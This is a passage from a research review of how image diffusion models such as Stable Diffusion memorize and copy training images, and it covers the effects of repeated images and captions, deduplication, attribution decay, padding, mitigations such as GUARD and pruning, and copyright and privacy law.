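These counts do not show the effect of repetition separately from that of other image features, so in 2023 Somepalli and colleagues ran controlled experiments. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images, making some five times as likely as the rest to be sampled during training. In one version, each repeated image kept the same caption. In another, it appeared with up to 20 different captions written by BLIP, an image-captioning model. They then generated 4,000 images from each model, using the kind of captions it was trained on, and reported the 95th percentile of the SSCD scores.

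That score was 0.638 without repetition. Repeating images together with their captions raised it to 0.663, while repeating images with varied captions lowered it to 0.576. With more repetition, the gap widened. Copying fell when the captions varied and generally rose when they were repeated, though in the repeated-caption case it peaked at a factor of ten on the LAION images.

Repeating an image still seems to increase copying somewhat even when its captions vary, but varied captions reduce copying by more. Comparing the 0.576 and 0.638 models doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the first had varied captions for the repeated images and the second had one caption for each image. In another pair of runs, every image had varied captions, and the score rose from 0.420 without repetition to 0.470 with it. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

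To test how captions affect copying, the team trained models on photographs of ten kinds of object and changed only the text. Copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image". It was higher when each picture had its own string of six random tokens (words or pieces of words), and highest with BLIP's individual descriptions. Somepalli and colleagues compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular images from the network's memory. This broadly agrees with Gu and colleagues' experiment with random labels, but here specific captions led to more copying when they also described the picture. Copying increased further when the team also trained the part of the network that processes text, especially with the BLIP and random captions.

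Product templates are a harder case because neither the images nor the captions repeat exactly. Yarkoni and colleagues tested whether a shared phrase is enough to trigger copying. They photographed a mug in three places, pasted 18 patterns onto each photograph and trained Stable Diffusion on the resulting 54 images, with captions such as "Floral Coffee Mug". The model produced copies of the templates. When the team used more realistic product pictures, the model no longer copied whole templates, but it still reproduced objects from them and blended several pictures into one. A shared phrase can therefore trigger copying even when the rest of the caption varies.

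Simple pictures may also be easier to memorize. In the LAION runs, outputs tended to score higher when their nearest training image had less detail, with a correlation of about −0.3. But SSCD gives false matches on simple textures, and those matches may explain part of the correlation.

### Changing the captions during training

If specific captions lead a model to reproduce the images they were paired with, a developer can reduce copying by giving each image many captions or by scrambling the ones it has. Somepalli and colleagues tried five versions of this idea on the 10,000 LAION images. The table gives the score that the top 5% of outputs reached.

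| Change during training | Nothing repeated | Images and captions repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions for each image | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Noise added to the encoded caption | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Some captions replaced with random words | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| Random words swapped or added | 0.638 | 0.669 |
| A word of the caption repeated | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Extra captions worked best by far. With them, fewer than 5% of the outputs scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a likely copy, even when images were repeated, whereas at least 5% scored 0.638 or more without them. Somepalli and colleagues report little effect on image quality, though it fell somewhat at high levels of repetition. Swapping or adding random words had no effect during training, but doing the same to the prompt of a finished model lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.555.

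New captions have a practical advantage over deletion. A developer who deletes near-duplicates needs a strict threshold to avoid losing images that only look similar, but giving such images new captions by mistake does little harm. The experiments used 10,000 images and an already trained model, so the size of the effect may differ for a model trained from the start on billions of images.

### When removing an image changes nothing

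Repetition and captions help explain why a model copies particular images. Researchers can also measure an image's influence by removing it from the training data and checking whether the output changes. Dai and Gifford (2026) found in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that, with enough training data, removing any single image often makes almost no difference, an effect they call attribution decay.

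Retraining a model once for every image would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built a generator that averages the predictions of several smaller diffusion models. They trained a different combination of these models on each image. With four models and two per image, there are six combinations, enough for six images. To remove the image used to train models 1 and 2, they switch those two off. Every other image has a different combination, so at least one of the remaining models was trained on it. With 10 models per image, 20 models would be enough for 184,756 images.

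They built 24 such generators, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. For each output, they kept the starting noise fixed, removed one training image at a time and recorded the largest change in the output. In some generators, they instead removed all the pictures of one person or by one artist. The largest change shrank steadily as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or content. They also retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, using sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, and saw the same trend.

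One output of a generator trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled an 18th-century view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the output hardly changed. A loose resemblance to a training image is therefore weak evidence that the output depended on that image.

These findings are consistent with the extraction of memorized images. Dai and Gifford note that they measured aggregate behaviour, and that large models still produce near-copies in about one in a million outputs. That figure comes from Carlini and colleagues' search and does not describe ordinary use. Dai and Gifford's largest training set was also thousands of times smaller than LAION. Averaging the predictions of models that have seen an image with those of models that haven't may itself make copying less likely.

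Removing one image at a time can also fail to detect copying when the image has duplicates. In the one-pixel example, the best guess from pure noise is 0.98. Removing one of the 99 copies of +1 changes it to 97/99, which still rounds to 0.98. No single copy of +1 matters by this test, even though the model returns +1 almost every time. Likewise, if the training set contains a hundred copies of a photograph, removing one would probably not change a near-copy of it in the output.

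Removing all of an artist's work doesn't fully solve the problem, because other people's pictures may contain it. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai calls the case speculative, but says a model could still generate something like the painting if traces of it, perhaps only parodies, remained in the training data.

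This matters in copyright disputes, because a company could argue that an output was not derived from a particular work if removing that work from the training data leaves the output unchanged. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes that courts will need other methods for assessing copying. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay occurs because large collections contain the same features many times. If so, removing duplicates could make each remaining image more influential, even as it reduces memorization.

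## What image generators still copy after duplicates are removed

If repeated images cause copying, a model trained without the repeats should copy less. Several groups have trained such models, though some changed other things at the same time.

### Finding near-duplicates among two billion images

The English-captioned part of LAION, called LAION-2B, has about two billion images, so checking every pair would take some 2 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, found a cheaper way. They started from lists of CLIP numbers, shortened each list with a small network, and sorted the lists into groups so that they only had to compare an image with its closest groups. To save memory, they stored only an approximation of each list. An image's distance to its own stored entry, d(x,x), is therefore not quite zero. They counted y as a duplicate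 of x when

|d(x,x) − d(x,y)| / d(x,x) < 0.01

In other words, x had to be almost exactly as far from y's entry as from its own.

The search took several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory and flagged about 680 million images, roughly a third of the collection. When Webster and colleagues checked a sample against the full CLIP numbers, 91% were near-duplicates. Webster later reported that around 500 million of the duplicates were identical files.

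The team then took 100 of the most-duplicated images and used Stable Diffusion to generate nine pictures from each caption. Many were near-copies of the originals. One caption, a German headline about Sylvester Stallone, produced the same photograph regardless of the starting noise. But the model did not copy some other heavily repeated images, so repetition alone was again not enough to cause copying.

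### Retraining without the duplicates

OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the training data of DALL-E 2, its 2022 text-to-image model. Its report *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a first search for copied images, in which an earlier model generated pictures from 50,000 training captions. A few hundred of the pictures were copies of the caption's original image. Almost all of these were simple vector graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI gives the example of a clock showing one o'clock, where the data also contained the same clock showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

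OpenAI used a neural network to find groups of similar-looking images and kept one image from each. To save time, it first sorted the images into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs with one clustering and 97% with five different ones, because a pair separated in one clustering may be together in another. Removing the duplicates cut the data by almost a quarter. OpenAI worried that this would hurt the model, since pictures of the same clock at different hours might help it learn to tell the time. But when it trained two models with identical settings, one with the duplicates and one without, human raters slightly preferred the one trained without them.

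OpenAI then repeated the search with a model trained without duplicates and found no copies, even after comparing all 50,000 outputs with the whole training set. Chance can't explain the drop from a few hundred copies to none, but the second model could still have a true copying rate of up to about 1 in 17,000 outputs. OpenAI does not say whether the two models differed only in their training data.

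Removing duplicates had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures, retrained their models and again generated about a million images. The number of training pictures they recovered fell from 1,280 to 986. Part of that fall reflects the smaller training set, since the share of training pictures recovered fell only from 2.6% to 2.2%. Most of the copying therefore remained, which fits the evidence that networks also memorize unique pictures when the training set is small.

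### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, removed duplicates before training version 2. It found them with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on images known to be heavily repeated. They took 8 million consecutive entries from LAION-2B, where images from similar web addresses are grouped together, and linked any two with an SSCD similarity score above 0.7. This produced about 50 clusters of at least 250 images each, some 45,000 images in total. They then prompted both models with 40 captions from each cluster. Version 1.4 copied images from some clusters, but only those whose captions were similar to one another. Version 2.1 copied almost nothing, and its few copies also came from clusters with similar captions.

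This shows that version 2.1 no longer produces most of the copies that the clusters would have predicted, but the same paper still reports likely copies in 1.2% of the model's outputs from user prompts.

Webster searched more widely, using the faster extraction method mentioned earlier. It relies on the fact that a memorized prompt often gives a sharp picture after a single denoising step, when an ordinary prompt still gives a blur. Webster scored the captions of the two million most-duplicated images by how much one step changed the starting noise. A second version, which needs no access to the network's internals, makes four one-step pictures from different noise and checks whether the same edges appear in the same places. Webster estimates that this takes about 2,000 times less computation than generating 500 finished pictures per caption.

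| Model | Duplicates removed? | Exact copies of the caption's image | Exact copies of another image | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Exact copies of the caption's image fell by 94% between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, and template copies fell by 53%. According to the paper's text, Webster found no exact copies in version 2, while its table lists four, but the drop is steep either way.

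The other rows can't be used to rank the models, because Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only on prompts that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1, and entered about 100 of them into Midjourney by hand. The counts for these two models therefore leave out any images they memorized that Stable Diffusion 1 did not. Midjourney has not published its training data, but Webster suspects that the company also removed duplicates, since its model made few exact copies. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1, and they still produced copies after further training on other pictures.

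### Why template copies survive

Many of the template copies came from online shops. One group comes from a series of pictures with "Shaw floors" in their captions, which show the same furnished room with different carpets. Suppose the series has 40 pictures, the carpet fills a quarter of the frame, and its pixels differ by 0.4 from one picture to the next. The distance between two whole pictures is √(0.4²/4) = 0.2. A filter that removes only pairs closer than 0.15 would keep all 40, so the training data would still contain the rest of the room 40 times. Real filters compare hashes or CLIP embeddings instead of pixels, but can fail in the same way. Webster found that template images had relatively few duplicates when compared whole, and suggests that they have many once the changing region is masked.

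The model reproduces the room exactly because its first guess is the one that minimizes error. If a prompt singles out the series, that guess is the average of the 40 pictures, which are identical except for the carpet.

Template copies are therefore weak evidence against the duplication explanation, because the data still contained this kind of repetition. A looser filter might remove it. OpenAI's filter removed pictures with meaningful differences, such as the clocks, and OpenAI found no copies when it later searched for them. Webster proposes a similar approach for LAION, based on SemDeDup, which removes images with closely related content even if they are not the same picture.

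### A rival explanation

Stable Diffusion 2 also has a different text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. Kim and No (2026) argue in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that this change, not the removal of duplicates, is the main reason exact copies became so rare.

Version 1 uses CLIP's text encoder, which always receives 77 tokens, including a marker at the start of the prompt and another at the end. It returns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each position. CLIP's training directly optimizes only the end marker's embedding, which therefore comes to summarize the whole caption. Version 1 fills empty positions by repeating the end marker. A ten-token prompt leaves 65 empty positions, and the image network receives nearly the same summary in all of them. According to Kim and No, every memorized prompt reported before their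 work had fewer than 40 tokens. Version 2 fills the empty positions with a neutral token instead.

They tested the idea on 458 prompts that made version 1.4 reproduce a single training image. For each prompt, they blanked some of the embeddings and compared the new picture with the one the model had made before. Blanking only the end marker changed almost nothing, and the two pictures had an average SSCD similarity score of 0.95. The score was 0.42 when they blanked the prompt's own words. It fell to 0.07 when they blanked the padding, so the model was no longer reproducing the training image.

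Version 1.4 thus depends heavily on the padding to reproduce a memorized image, but this doesn't show that the padding caused the memorization. The network was trained with repeated end markers, so blanking them also removes an input it had learned to rely on. Comparing versions 1 and 2 can't show whether padding was the cause either, because the training data and the text encoder changed together. A direct test would require training four otherwise identical models, with and without duplicates and with each kind of padding.

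Some of the other evidence separates the effects of padding and repetition. The CIFAR-10 models receive no text, so padding cannot explain why they copied less after Carlini and colleagues removed the duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues found more copying when they repeated images and captions while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, which already had the neutral padding. Padding also can't explain why version 1.4 copies one image and not another, since every short prompt is padded the same way and very few lead to copies. Version 2 still makes template copies, even though its padding doesn't repeat the end marker. Padding probably makes exact copies easier to trigger in version 1, while repetition and captions do more to determine which images the model memorizes.

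### Removing an image or hiding it

Kim and No used their finding to reduce copying in models that are already trained. They padded the prompt with exclamation marks instead of end markers and blanked the one end marker that remained. The average SSCD score between the new pictures and the original copies fell to 0.08. On 1,500 prompts that had not led to copies, measured image quality and match with the prompt barely changed.

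Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, change the sampler instead. Their method, GUARD, looks for tokens that get unusually high attention, which is the weight the network gives each token when it draws a part of the picture. It then makes an extra prediction in which those tokens count for less, and combines three predictions at each step:

guided = without prompt + s × (softened − without prompt) − r × (with prompt − without prompt)

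The middle term steers generation towards the prompt's general content, and the last term steers it away from the prediction that would lead to the copy. Zhao and colleagues tested GUARD on prompts that produced strong copies, with SSCD scores above 0.7, and measured how similar the outputs were to the training image.

| Copies | Average SSCD without GUARD | GUARD set for least copying | GUARD set for best match to the prompt |
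|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.206 |
| Template, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Template, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.193 | 0.558 |

Template copies were harder to suppress, especially when the pictures also had to follow the prompt closely. For exact copies in version 1.4, the end marker gets far more attention than usual. Zhao and colleagues did not see this for template copies in version 2.0, which is another sign that Kim and No's account applies mainly to exact copies. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026), Joo, Kim and colleagues weaken the padding and strengthen the prompt's own words. They report that settings chosen on Stable Diffusion also reduced template copies in DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder.

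None of the three methods changes the network's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the methods off. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, similarly argues that limits on prompts may reduce how much memorized material the model outputs but don't change what it has memorized.

Pruning deletes the small set of weights that appear to produce a copy, but the pruned model can often still reproduce the memorized image. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two pruning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before pruning, the captions brought back 98% of the memorized images. Afterwards, they brought back 20% with one method and none with the other. But searching for other numerical inputs to replace the encoded captions recovered 99% and 72%, respectively. The same search recovered at most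 2% of images that the model had not memorized, so it was not simply forcing the network to draw any picture. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results.

The search shows that the pruned network still retains the image. It is not extraction, because it uses the original image as its target and so would not help someone who has never seen it. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different inputs can produce the same image through different activity in the network, which may be why deleting a few weights fails to remove the image.

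One proposed defense is to retrain the whole network. The developer collects inputs that trigger a memorized image and trains the model to produce similar but different pictures for them, alongside ordinary training images. After retraining, the search recovered 2% of the memorized images from version 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0, and image quality did not decline. However, the developer has to know which images the model memorized, and a different kind of search might still recover more of them.

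### Newer models

Little of this evidence concerns recent models. Kim and No write that nobody had systematically examined the newer image generators Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts.

Zhao and colleagues ran a small test of Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts from Webster's list. Only 39 produced images with an SSCD similarity score above 0.3, and these averaged 0.337, well below the 0.5 that usually suggests a copy. So Stable Diffusion 3 seems to have stopped reproducing most of the images that earlier models copied. But the prompts were chosen for those earlier models, so the test would miss any other images that version 3 had memorized. Finding those would take a new search based on Stable Diffusion 3's own training data.

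### Whether the weights contain the image

Memorization also matters under EU privacy law. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They should judge each case separately, and treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from its training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A model that returns a photograph of an identifiable person when given their name would have trouble meeting that standard. Hiding the photograph from ordinary prompts might not be enough if someone with the weights could still recover it.

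Courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, while a Munich court found that ChatGPT did contain a copy of song lyrics. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect copyright law to treat a language model as containing a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, although they consider that unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including one against Stability AI.) If courts applied the same test to image generators, they would probably find that Stable Diffusion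 1.4 contains a copy of the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, but not of images that someone can recover only by starting from the image itself.
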